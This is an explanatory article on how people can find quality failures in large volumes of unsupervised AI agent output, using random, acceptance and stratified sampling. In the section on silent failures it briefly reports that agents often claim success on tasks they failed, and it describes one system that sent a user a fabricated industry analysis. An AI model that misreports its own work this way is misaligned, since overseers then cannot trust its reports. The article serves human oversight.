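# Detecting quality failures in the work of AI agents that no human supervised

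## Why agents' work cannot all be checked, and what counts as a failure

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. It works through tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a company database. Its output is the finished item it hands over, such as a code change, a report, a dataset or a reply to a customer. The transcript is the log of what the agent read, wrote and did along the way. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

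### How people come to answer for work they did not watch

Some agent systems are deliberately built to run without anyone watching them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system with one human operator and about 40 scheduled jobs, each of which runs at a set hour and sends the operator its results.

In software teams, the change has been less deliberate. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it. Osmani interprets data from Faros AI, which sells products in this market, as showing that teams then began to merge code unread without ever deciding to. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year,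 and that its customers said many pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review before they join a project) were skimmed rather than read closely. Anthropic was launching an automated reviewer at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

The volume of changes has since grown far too large to skim. Anthropic (2026) averaged around 2,500 merged code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The software developer Simon Willison, describing the company's chart in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), puts weekday merges at around 1,000 in January and the peak at 30,401 on 9 September. Spending five minutes on each of 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 300 people. Few companies merge anywhere near this many changes. At Honeycomb, a more ordinary software firm, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from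 about 30 to about 74 (*30 to 70 PRs a Day*). A team can still read 74 changes a day, but incidents at Honeycomb grew roughly in line with the number of changes, so even a steady error rate meant more errors to find.

A company between these two might have agents that produce 10,000 code changes, customer replies, data tables and short research reports a week. One reviewer is responsible for all of this work but can check only 200 outputs, or 2%. At ten minutes each, those checks take 33 hours, most of a working week. Checking all 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, the full-time work of about 42 people.

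### What counts as a failure

A quality failure is an output that does not meet the standard set for the work, whether or not anyone has noticed. In practice, that standard is often flawed. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without naming a file path, graded by a test that looks for the script at one particular path. An agent can follow the instructions perfectly and still fail. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off, but the run failed because the test's designers had not thought of that solution.

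Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field, working separately, should agree on whether an output passes. If they would disagree, the number of failures depends on how vague the standard is as well as how good the work is. A reviewer with 10,000 outputs of different kinds therefore needs several standards, since "correct" means something very different for a data table than for a market survey.

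### Visible and silent failures

A person or a simple program can detect a visible failure without judging the content of the work, for example when the run crashes, the file is missing, or the agent replies that it could not do the task. Detecting a silent failure requires judging the content, as when a report arrives on time and in the right format but its main figure is wrong.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a close reading of agent runs, describes how an ordinary mistake can produce a wrong result. A model writing a data-analysis script guessed that a column was named "age", when the file had "AGE_YRS". Checks the model had written into the script kept it from crashing, so it ran to the end and returned an average age of 0.0 or a count of zero customers. After reading the result, the model identified zero as an impossible average age and corrected the code. A count of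 zero customers is more dangerous because it could be true.

The fault may also be in a tool. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with API replies that are well formed and carry the usual success code but contain the wrong number. At a fault rate of 25%, agents with no safeguard got 24.6% of their answers wrong, which suggests that nearly every wrong number reached an answer.

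A language model can also make an error more convincing. In Wu's system, a bug saved a web error page in a store meant to hold news for the model. The model then wrote an industry analysis about a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models). Every automated test had passed, and the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The share of failures that are silent depends a good deal on the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 published runs of customer-service agents from tau2-bench, a benchmark that grades each run by the final state of a database, and classified the 1,730 failures by the agent's closing message. Failures that ended with a claim of completion, which Advani calls false success, made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. The share was only 3% in telecom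 tasks, where a simulated customer could independently verify the state of things. That may well be why the share was lower, though one such domain is not enough to establish this. Advani classified the messages by word patterns, and a human check of 200 cases agreed with the classification 91.5% of the time. About a fifth of all failures could not be clearly classified. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, have since had successors, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between settings.

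*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems in which several agents cooperate, reports that a higher share of failures, 75%, were silent. But it uses a looser definition, counting a failure as silent if the system raised no error. The most common kind, at 48% of failures, was a missing or underspecified answer, which a monitoring program would miss but a person who opened the output would often see at once. A wrong number in a finished report can get past both the program and the reader.

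Wu documented 22 silent incidents, which lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. People found about 70% of the failures by looking at the output, while unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for each piece of code, caught almost none. This is a good reason to read some of the work, but a reader may not catch 70% of silent failures, because Wu's collection comes from one system and leaves out any failures that nobody found.

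### Scattered and systematic errors

Errors also differ in whether they share a cause. In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds in software that extracts facts from medical records. An error is systematic if, for example, a term is missing from the program's dictionary, so the program misses it every time and adding the term fixes every case. The errors they call random come from things like a novel misspelling or a very rare context. These have no common cause, and writing a special rule for each one tends to make the program worse elsewhere.

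Suppose 300 of the week's 10,000 outputs are wrong. If the errors are scattered, a reviewer who reads 200 outputs at random will find and correct about six, leaving about 294. If all 300 come from an instruction that gives the wrong tax rate, those six may be enough to reveal the cause, and the company can correct the instruction and rerun the affected work. Until somebody notices, though, the systematic error does more harm, because it shifts every figure in the same direction, while scattered errors partly cancel out when the figures are added up.

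How to classify invented content is disputed. Patterson and colleagues put it in neither class because the model produces it independently of the source text. Wu's evidence suggests otherwise, since all four fabrications in that system traced back to polluted input, such as error logs or stale alerts, which a repair to the system could keep out. Four cases from one system do not settle the dispute, but they give a reviewer a reason to look for a cause before attributing an invented figure to chance.

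Agents are prone to systematic error because a batch (a set of outputs from one process, judged together) often comes from copies of one model working from the same instructions. Every copy has the same gaps in its knowledge and has to interpret any ambiguity in those instructions. Text generation is partly random, so two runs will differ in wording and sometimes in result, but this randomness does little to remove a mistaken assumption that all the copies share.

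Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, measured how often models fail the same question twice. They used questions that loan officers ask about mortgage applicants' bank statements, with two different sets of documents for each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the second version 76% of the time when it had failed the first, but only 7% of the time when it had passed the first. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 67% and 10%. Toles and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from false beliefs in the model and not from chance. The difference in failure rates does not quite establish that on its own, because some questions are harder than others, and a model that guesses on the hard ones will also tend to fail them twice. But they also read 36 faulty answers from Gemini and found false beliefs, such as that all wire transfers are international, which supports their conclusion.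 An agent with that belief will misjudge domestic wire transfers wherever the question comes up.

Identical wrong answers are harder to explain by task difficulty. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports on an image task whose answer is a sequence of eight colours, so a great many wrong answers are possible. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

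One consequence is that asking several copies and trusting the majority helps less than it seems to. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave two-choice questions to ten copies of a small model and found that the correlation between any two copies' errors, written ρ, averaged 0.70. They convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

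N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, N_eff is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. More copies hardly help, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.43. The model was old and the questions were meant to catch common misconceptions, so the correlation among current agents may be quite different, but the 1/ρ limit applies whatever the correlation is.

Using different models reduces the overlap in failures but doesn't remove it, particularly when the instructions stay the same. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave a range of coding agents and models the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 trial cases and ran them on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the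 failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures were traced to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. The specification came from a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written by people also failed together more often than chance would predict. The overlap was only partial, so a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

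### How many, which ones, and why

A reviewer who finds six failures may have found six separate problems or one problem that caused all six. How many outputs are wrong, which ones are wrong, and why they went wrong are different questions. They are easy to confuse, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

Suppose the error rate, the share of outputs in the batch that are failures, is 5%, so the week's work contains 500 failures. A random sample of 200 outputs would include about ten of them, from which the reviewer can estimate the total with a calculable margin of error. The other 490 or so remain in the batch, unidentified. If the reviewer instead picks the 200 outputs that look most suspicious and finds 80 failures, the company can stop those 80 from going out, but the reviewer can't reliably estimate the error rate from that sample. The reviewer knows only that the rate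 is at least 0.8%, and it could easily be several times that.

Neither count shows why a run failed. To learn that, someone has to read the transcripts and find the step where the run went wrong, such as a customer table that had lost a column or instructions that named last year's price list. Knowing the cause can also help identify bad outputs, because the reviewer can search for every run that used the old price list. The search will miss the scattered errors, because they have no shared cause.

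## What a random sample can establish

To estimate how many of the week's 10,000 outputs are wrong, the reviewer can check 200 that a computer has picked at random. Because the draw is random, the sample's error rate differs from the batch's only by chance, and the reviewer can use probability theory to calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

A random sample's margin of error depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of the batch they cover. For 200 checks, the margin is only about 1% narrower in a batch of 10,000 than in a batch of a million. Checking 2% of every batch is therefore a poor rule. It would require 2,000 checks on a batch of 100,000, which may be more than necessary, but only 10 on a batch of 500, which is too few to be of much use.

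### When every check comes back clean

If a share p of the batch is wrong, one randomly chosen output is correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. (This ignores the slight change in the batch as the reviewer takes outputs out of it, which hardly matters when the sample is small.) By convention, a clean sample rules out any error rate that would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

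(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n outputs contains no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, takes the rule from Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" After 300 clean checks, the failure rate could still be 1%, or 100 failures among 10,000 outputs. After 200, the most the reviewer can do, it could be 1.5%, or 150 failures. If 50 of the 10,000 outputs are failures, a sample of 200 will miss all of them 37% of the time.

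Some software gives a higher limit for the same data. A standard 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but when the sample contains no failures, the lower limit is zero and the true rate cannot fall below it. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval therefore has 97.5% confidence. Its upper limit is about 3.7/n, or 1.8% for 200 checks. Both limits are correct, and a reviewer can use either one if they know which the program has printed.

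The upper bound from a clean sample is the highest failure rate the data plausibly allow, not the most likely one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper bound in later calculations as a precaution can lead to worse decisions. A company that budgeted for 150 corrections after every clean sample would be planning for the worst case every week. Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the sample with what people already know. If the same agents have had a failure rate of about 0.5% for months, 0.5% is a more sensible guess for this week than zero or 1.5%.

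The rule also limits a rate, so the number of failures it allows grows with the batch. After 300 clean checks, it allows 100 failures in 10,000 outputs and 1,000 in 100,000. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) examines the same difficulty in a single long document, where one false statement may make the whole document unsound. In its model, a report is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims, and a reviewer checks five claims and finds nothing wrong. If the report makes ten claims, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to 82%. If it makes 80 claims, the probability rises only to 53%, because five checks will miss both false claims 88% of the time. Raising it to 80% would take 40 clean checks.

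That result depends on the number of errors staying fixed as the report grows. When Bańka and Chudziak instead made one in five claims false at every report length, the value of a clean check fell much less, from 82% to 76%. Real agent reports probably lie between the two cases, since a longer report offers more chances to go wrong.

### When some checks fail

If 10 of the 200 outputs fail, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, or 500 failures in the batch. The usual textbook formula for the margin of error around an observed rate r is

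r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n)

which here gives 5% plus or minus 3 percentage points. It relies on a bell-curve approximation that works badly when failures are rare, and rare failures are what everyone is hoping for. With one failure in 200, the lower limit comes out below zero. With none, the formula gives 0% plus or minus 0, as if 200 checks had proved the batch perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for samples of fewer than a few hundred.

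Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend an exact confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For 10 failures in a sample of 200, the 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. If the true failure rate were 2.4%, only 2.5% of samples would contain 10 or more failures, and if it were 9.0%, only 2.5% would contain 10 or fewer. A batch of 10,000 therefore probably contains between 240 and 900 failures, which is a wide range for most of a week's checking. Precision improves with the square root of the number of checks, so halving the width would take about 800 checks.

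Whether 200 checks are enough depends on the decision. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) chose about 200 transcripts when planning how to measure flaws in tests of agents, because that keeps the margin of error under 5 percentage points for rates up to 10%. A sample of this size is enough to tell a 3% error rate from a 15% one, but not to show whether new instructions have reduced the rate from 5% to 4%.

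In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), agents revising drafts of research papers added or changed 1,192 numbers. Nguyen and Bagci drew 300 of these at random and had two language models recompute each one from the raw data. Both models found the same 13 numbers wrong, a rate of 4.3%, with an exact interval from about 2.3% to 7.3%. The true interval is slightly narrower because the sample includes a quarter of all the numbers. The models disagreed about nine more. If all nine were errors, the rate would be 7.3%, so uncertainty about what counts as an error could raise the estimate about as much as sampling uncertainty could.

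### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

A manager who only has to decide whether to release a batch may not need to estimate its failure rate. In acceptance sampling, the reviewer chooses in advance the sample size n and the largest number of failures c that the company will tolerate in the sample. The company accepts the whole batch if the sample contains at most c failures and rejects it otherwise.

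Acceptance sampling comes from the telephone industry. Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) aimed to protect the buyer of a product at the lowest cost of inspection, and the tables in their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) were developed through use on products for the Bell System. The US military then applied the method to bullets in the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains that testing every bullet would leave none to fire. Reading an agent's report does not destroy it, but NIST's other reasons for sampling, that full inspection costs too much or takes too long, fit agents' work well.

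Consider the plan "check 200, accept the batch if at most 5 fail". If the error rate is p, the probability of acceptance is the sum of the probabilities of finding 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 failures:

P(accept) = Σ C(200, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(200 − i), for i from 0 to 5

where C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs out of 200. The plan then works out as follows.

| Error rate | Failures among 10,000 | Average failures in the sample | Chance of acceptance |
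|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 98% |
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 79% |
| 3% | 300 | 6 | 44% |
| 4% | 400 | 8 | 19% |
| 5% | 500 | 10 | 6% |

A graph of the last column against the first is the plan's operating curve. An ideal curve would drop straight from 100% to zero at the worst rate the company will accept, but only checking everything achieves that. The curve of any real plan slopes, which creates two risks. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the customary levels as 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's. At those levels, this plan distinguishes batches with an error rate of about 1.3% from batches with a rate of about 4.6%. Between those rates, whether a batch passes depends heavily on chance.

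Lowering c makes the plan accept fewer bad batches but reject more good ones. If the company tolerates only two failures in 200, a batch with a 3% error rate passes 6% of the time, but the plan also rejects about a third of batches at 1%. Reducing both risks together takes more checks, sometimes many more. In an example from the textbook chapter, which uses a batch of 500 and allows somewhat higher risks, separating an error rate of 5% from one of 15% takes 51 checks, while separating 5% from 8% takes 226.

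After rejecting a batch, a factory may inspect the rest of it and replace the bad items. This limits the average error rate of what it ships, because the worst batches nearly always get a full inspection. For the plan above, the limit is about 1.6%. The company in this example can't work that way, since each rejection would mean another 9,800 checks. It would more likely look for a cause in the failed outputs, correct it, rerun the work and sample the new batch. It must not draw a fresh sample from the same unchanged batch in the hope of a better result. At an error rate of 3%, allowing a second sample raises the chance of acceptance from 44% to 69%.

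Other plans can achieve the same risks with fewer checks. For a batch of 1,000, one plan in the textbook chapter replaces a single sample of 134 with a first sample of 88. The inspector accepts the batch if at most one item fails, rejects it if four or more fail, and takes another 88 if two or three fail. In a sequential plan, the inspector decides after every check whether to accept the batch, reject it or keep checking.

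Klie and colleagues compared acceptance sampling plans with confidence intervals for checking data annotation, in which people label examples for training or testing models. They report that acceptance sampling needed up to 50% fewer checks. They calculated that figure for batches of 1,000, using the best plan, a sequential one with an upper limit on the number of checks. The reduction varied a lot when they tried the plans on datasets with known errors. On a set of news sentences, 6.4% of them wrong and so far above the limit, the sequential plan needed about 92 checks under strict requirements, where an interval would have needed 803 or more. On a set of film reviews with 2% wrong and looser requirements, the sequential plan needed 155 checks, the interval 260, and the ordinary single-sample plan 305.

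The comparison also makes acceptance sampling look slightly better than it is, because a plan gives the company only a decision to accept or reject, while an interval gives it a figure it can track from week to week. A reviewer who checks a fixed sample of 200 can get both from the same count of failures. A reviewer who stops as soon as the decision is clear can't use the ordinary interval, because the stopping point depends on the failures found.

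All of this assumes that the batch contains one kind of work. The definition in *Attribute Sampling Plans* requires items produced under uniform conditions, and tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post that applies the method to agents, warns against mixing workflows for the same reason. A batch might contain 9,500 customer replies, 50 of them wrong, and 500 research reports, 100 of them wrong. The overall error rate is 1.5%, so the plan would accept the batch 92% of the time, and the reports would go out with one in five wrong. The sample would contain only about ten reports. A rejection would not be much better, because it would hold up thousands of replies that were nearly all fine. The arithmetic is correct for the average of the two processes, but nobody needs to make a decision about that average. Sampling each kind of work separately, as its own stratum, avoids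 the problem.

### When errors come in groups

Reviewers sometimes sample whole runs instead of individual outputs. For example, they might pick 20 runs and read all ten outputs from each, which is convenient because they have to understand only 20 tasks. But if a run started from the wrong price list, all ten of its outputs may be wrong, and a reviewer learns little more from reading all ten than from reading one.

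The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if outputs from one run are no more alike than outputs from different runs, and 1 if all the outputs of a run always pass or fail together. When outputs are independent, the variance of the number of failures in a run of m outputs is m times the variance for a single output. Correlation adds a term for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and the total grows by a factor called the design effect:

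design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent checks. With ten outputs per run and a within-run correlation of ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so checking 200 outputs from 20 runs is equivalent to about 36 independent checks. The margin of error on an estimated error rate of 5% grows from 3 points to 7, and if all 200 outputs are clean, the true error rate could still be about 8%.

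If ρ were 1, the sample would be worth 20 checks, one for each run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that adjusts the standard error for how alike the results within each group are, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess ρ. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for such calculations, cites the earlier paper for cases where the corrected standard error was more than three times the uncorrected one. If it is three times as large, 200 checks are worth about 22 independent ones.

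Less is known about how strongly agents' errors cluster. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) mostly ran agents 64 times on each question. They found values of ρ between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. The models are now old, and the figures describe repeated attempts at one question, whereas ten different outputs from one run could be more or less alike. Still, they suggest that 0.5 is a reasonable value for planning.

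Mustahsan and colleagues advise trying more questions fewer times each. If differences between questions account for five times as much variance as differences between attempts, 400 attempts spread evenly over 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 400 spread evenly over ten. For a reviewer, likewise, one output from each of 200 runs is a far better sample than ten outputs from each of 20.

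If the computer draws 200 of the 10,000 outputs separately and at random, the calculation holds for this batch even if one bad instruction caused all the errors. The outputs already exist, and each is either right or wrong, so it doesn't matter how the errors came about. Klie and colleagues list independent errors among the assumptions of their method, but the reviewer doesn't need that assumption here.

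Shared causes matter again when someone uses this week's sample to predict next week's work. All the week's agents may have run on one model with one set of instructions, and in that respect the whole week is a single observation. Changing one line of the instructions can double the error rate the following week, and checking more of the earlier outputs would not have predicted it. Nguyen and Bagci's sample has the same limit. Its 300 numbers are good evidence about the 1,192 they came from, but those 1,192 came from only ten research projects, so they are weak evidence about how often agents get numbers wrong in general.

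### When the checker is wrong

The calculations so far also assume that the person checking each output always judges it correctly. Medical trials have a similar problem, because researchers can miss side effects. When a trial reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients took part.

When a sample contains no detected failures, the limit of 3/n has to be divided by the share of failures the checker catches. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many clean reviews it takes to rule out an error rate of 5%, assuming that a second look removes any false alarms. A checker who misses nothing needs 59, one who catches 80% of failures needs about 75, and one who catches half needs 119. Reviewers often miss more errors than they expect, and a company can't make this adjustment if it has never measured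 how many they miss.

A checker's mistakes can cause an acceptance plan to accept bad batches and reject good ones. In a batch with an error rate of 5%, a checker who catches half the failures will record about five failures in a sample of 200 instead of ten, and the plan will accept the batch 62% of the time instead of 6%. A checker who wrongly fails 2% of correct outputs will reject a perfect batch about one time in five. Checking more outputs makes the estimated error rate more precise but does not correct for the checker's mistakes.

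Nguyen and Bagci's sample shows how much an estimated error rate can depend on the checker. A member of their team recomputed 122 of the 300 numbers by hand, including every one that either model had flagged as an error. The team member confirmed errors in 10 of the 13 numbers that both models had flagged and 4 of the 9 that only one had flagged, and found 2 errors that both had missed. This raised the error count from 13 to 16 and the estimated error rate from 4.3% to 5.3% for the same sample. A second person then recomputed 50 of the same numbers and disagreed with the first on three.

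## Choosing which outputs to check

A plain random sample can miss a rare kind of output. Suppose the week's 10,000 outputs include 50 tax summaries, and all 50 are wrong because their template contains last year's tax rate. A random sample of 200 contains no tax summaries about 37% of the time. It contains exactly one about as often, and the reviewer could easily mistake that failure for an isolated error. A reviewer who sets aside a few checks for tax summaries will find the problem on the first check. Even if only half of the summaries were wrong, five checks would turn up at least one error 97% of the time.

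To single out tax summaries for checking, a reviewer has to know or guess that they deserve separate attention. Reviewers disagree about how far to act on such guesses.

### Random or suspicious outputs

Many reviewers rely heavily on rules of thumb to choose which outputs to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of how agents report on their own work, cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. The case for going straight to suspicious outputs is that random checks mostly land on good work. If the error rate is 5%, about 190 of every 200 random checks will do so.

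Random checks are useful because failures among hand-picked outputs reveal almost nothing about the rest. In the earlier example, 80 failures among 200 suspicious outputs showed only that the overall error rate was at least 0.8%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) also gives a formula for the upper limit, which is 98.8% here because every unchecked output could be wrong.

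*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of choosing which outputs to check, using DistilBERT, a small language model, to label texts as positive or negative. Checking 200 random outputs found about 16 to 23 mistakes, depending on the dataset. Favouring outputs in which the model had low confidence found 75 to 85, but that range is somewhat inflated because this method can draw the same output more than once. With 800 checks on the smallest dataset, it counted an average of 350 failures, although the dataset contains only about 141. A method that also favoured low-confidence outputs but never repeated one found 36 to 76 mistakes in 200 checks, still far more than random sampling.

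Random sampling was among the best of the seven methods for estimating the model's accuracy. The worst was a method that had found 70 to 79 failures, probably because it left too few checks for the large group of outputs that looked fine. DistilBERT is old and its task is much simpler than an agent's, so the exact numbers won't apply to agents. The conflict between finding failures and estimating accuracy should still apply, because it comes from how the checks are distributed rather than from the model.

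The better method therefore depends on what the reviewer needs. A manager deciding whether to release a batch needs to know the error rate, while an editor with two hours before a deadline needs to find the failures. A reviewer who needs both can check 100 random outputs and 100 suspicious ones, and count the errors in each group separately. At an error rate of 5%, cutting the random sample from 200 to 100 widens its margin of error from about 3 points to about 4.

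An output may also be worth checking because an error in it would be expensive. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) simulated a system that approves payments automatically. In one set of card transactions, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved transactions, so counting errors alone would have underestimated the loss.

Reviewers can check suspicious outputs more often and still estimate the error rate, provided that every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If a suspicious output has a 1 in 10 chance and an ordinary one has a 1 in 100 chance, each suspicious output in the sample counts as 10 outputs and each ordinary one as 100. This weighting makes the estimate right on average, but the estimate can vary widely between samples because each failure found among the ordinary outputs adds 100 failures to it.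 Even so, of the methods Asgari and colleagues tried, those of this kind best balanced finding failures with estimating accuracy.

### Dividing the checks among strata

Stratified sampling is a simpler way to give some outputs more attention. The reviewer divides the batch into strata before looking at any results and draws a separate random sample from each. If stratum h contains N_h of the N outputs, and a share r_h of its sample fails, the estimated error rate of the batch is

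r = Σ (N_h / N) × r_h

Suppose the reviewer checks 50 outputs from each of four strata. One of 50 customer replies fails, along with 3 of 50 code changes, 10 of 50 research reports and all 50 tax summaries. That makes 64 failures in 200 checks, or 32%, but the tax summaries took up a quarter of the checks and are only 0.5% of the batch. If there are 7,000 replies, 2,000 code changes, 950 reports and 50 tax summaries, the weighted estimate is

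0.70 × 2% + 0.20 × 6% + 0.095 × 20% + 0.005 × 100% = 5%

The weighted estimate is right on average however the reviewer divides the checks, as long as each stratum gets at least one. The division does affect how far a typical estimate falls from the truth. Equal division gives every stratum the same number of checks, and proportional division follows the sizes of the strata. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also takes account of how mixed each stratum is, and makes the number of checks proportional to

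N_h × √(r_h(1 − r_h))

The square root is largest when half the outputs in a stratum fail. It is zero when they all pass or all fail, so one check is enough in those cases. For this batch, the three rules give the following numbers of checks.

| Kind of work | Outputs | Share wrong | Equal | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer replies | 7,000 | 2% | 50 | 140 | 106 |
| Code changes | 2,000 | 6% | 50 | 40 | 52 |
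| Research reports | 950 | 20% | 50 | 19 | 41 |
| Tax summaries | 50 | 100% | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical error of the estimate | | | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |

A plain random sample of 200 has a typical error of 1.5 points, so equal division is slightly worse here than not using strata. Equal division can still be better if the manager has to decide about each kind of work separately. The 95% interval for the error rate of research reports runs from 10% to 34% with 10 failures in 50 reports, and from 6% to 46% with 4 failures in 19.

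Proportional division leaves only one check for tax summaries, which is too few unless nearly all of them are wrong. A minimum of, say, five checks per stratum is an easy fix. Taking the extra four from the customer replies increases the typical error by less than a hundredth of a point.

Neyman allocation requires the error rates the reviewer is trying to find, so Choi and colleagues start with a pilot. The reviewer checks ten outputs from each stratum, estimates how mixed the successes and failures are in each, and divides the remaining checks accordingly. They add half a success and half a failure to each stratum's pilot counts so that the reviewer doesn't treat a stratum as perfect after ten clean checks.

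The reviewer shouldn't then pool the pilot with the later checks. A stratum that by chance looked too good in the pilot will get few further checks, so the mistake will persist, while one that looked too bad will get more checks, which will shrink the mistake. When failures are uncommon, pooling therefore makes the estimated error rate too low on average. Choi and colleagues instead count the pilot's failures directly and use only the later checks to estimate failures in the rest of the stratum.

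### Strata based on the model's confidence

A reviewer can also stratify outputs by how confident the model was in each one. Choi and colleagues tested two ways to estimate accuracy, this one and an automated judge. They asked ten models up to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and had each model give the probability that its answer was right.

Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but the stated probabilities were often far off. On a second test, whose questions include images, all eight models were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence was 10 percentage points above its accuracy, and the largest gap was nearly 60. Anyone who took these probabilities at face value would badly overestimate the quality of the work. Stratified sampling uses them only to sort answers into strata, and reviewers then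 estimate the quality of each stratum by checking a sample of its answers.

To measure the benefit, Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5, which had answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. They divided its answers into bands by stated confidence, merged any band with fewer than 25 answers, and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 checks split equally among the bands, the typical error was 4.56 points. It fell to 2.46 points with proportional division and 2.41 with an ideal Neyman allocation that used the true error rates.

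The usual formula gives about 2.8 points for a plain random sample of 200 of these answers. Confidence strata with proportional division therefore need about a fifth fewer checks for the same precision, a useful but modest reduction. Dividing the checks equally among the strata is a much bigger mistake than ignoring confidence, since 200 checks divided that way are only as precise as about 73 random ones. Most of the answers were in a few large bands, and equal division put too many checks in the small ones. Choi and colleagues also warn against checking mainly low-confidence outputs, because that underrepresents high-confidence errors.

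These were simulated audits of multiple-choice answers, each with a single probability attached. An agent's report may contain forty claims, some well supported and others guessed, so one confidence figure for the whole report might be much worse at separating good reports from bad ones. A company could test this with little effort by asking its agents for a confidence figure with each report and, after a few weeks of checks, comparing error rates across confidence levels.

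### Active testing

In active testing, the reviewer uses a model's predictions to choose the outputs that will be most informative to check, then estimates overall quality from those checks. The method dates from 2021 and at first required too much computation for large models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed to choose the checks and added a way to track the estimate's accuracy as checking proceeds.

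*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that write out their answers. A cheaper model attempts each task ten times, and attempts that give the same answer are grouped together. Tasks on which all ten attempts agree form one stratum, and the rest are divided into four more according to how widely the attempts vary. The method then uses the cheaper model's level of agreement in place of the unknown error rates in an approximate Neyman allocation. People then check the stronger model's outputs and weight the results as in any stratified sample.

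On four tests, stratified sampling needed 15% to 28% fewer checks than random sampling for the same accuracy, with an average saving of 23%. On one test, 144 checks gave an estimate as accurate as 200 random ones would. Earlier methods that weighted each output individually did no better than random sampling. They gave very large weights to tasks that were easy for the cheaper model but that the stronger model got wrong, and these tasks were common enough to make the estimates unstable. Strata are safer because a poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

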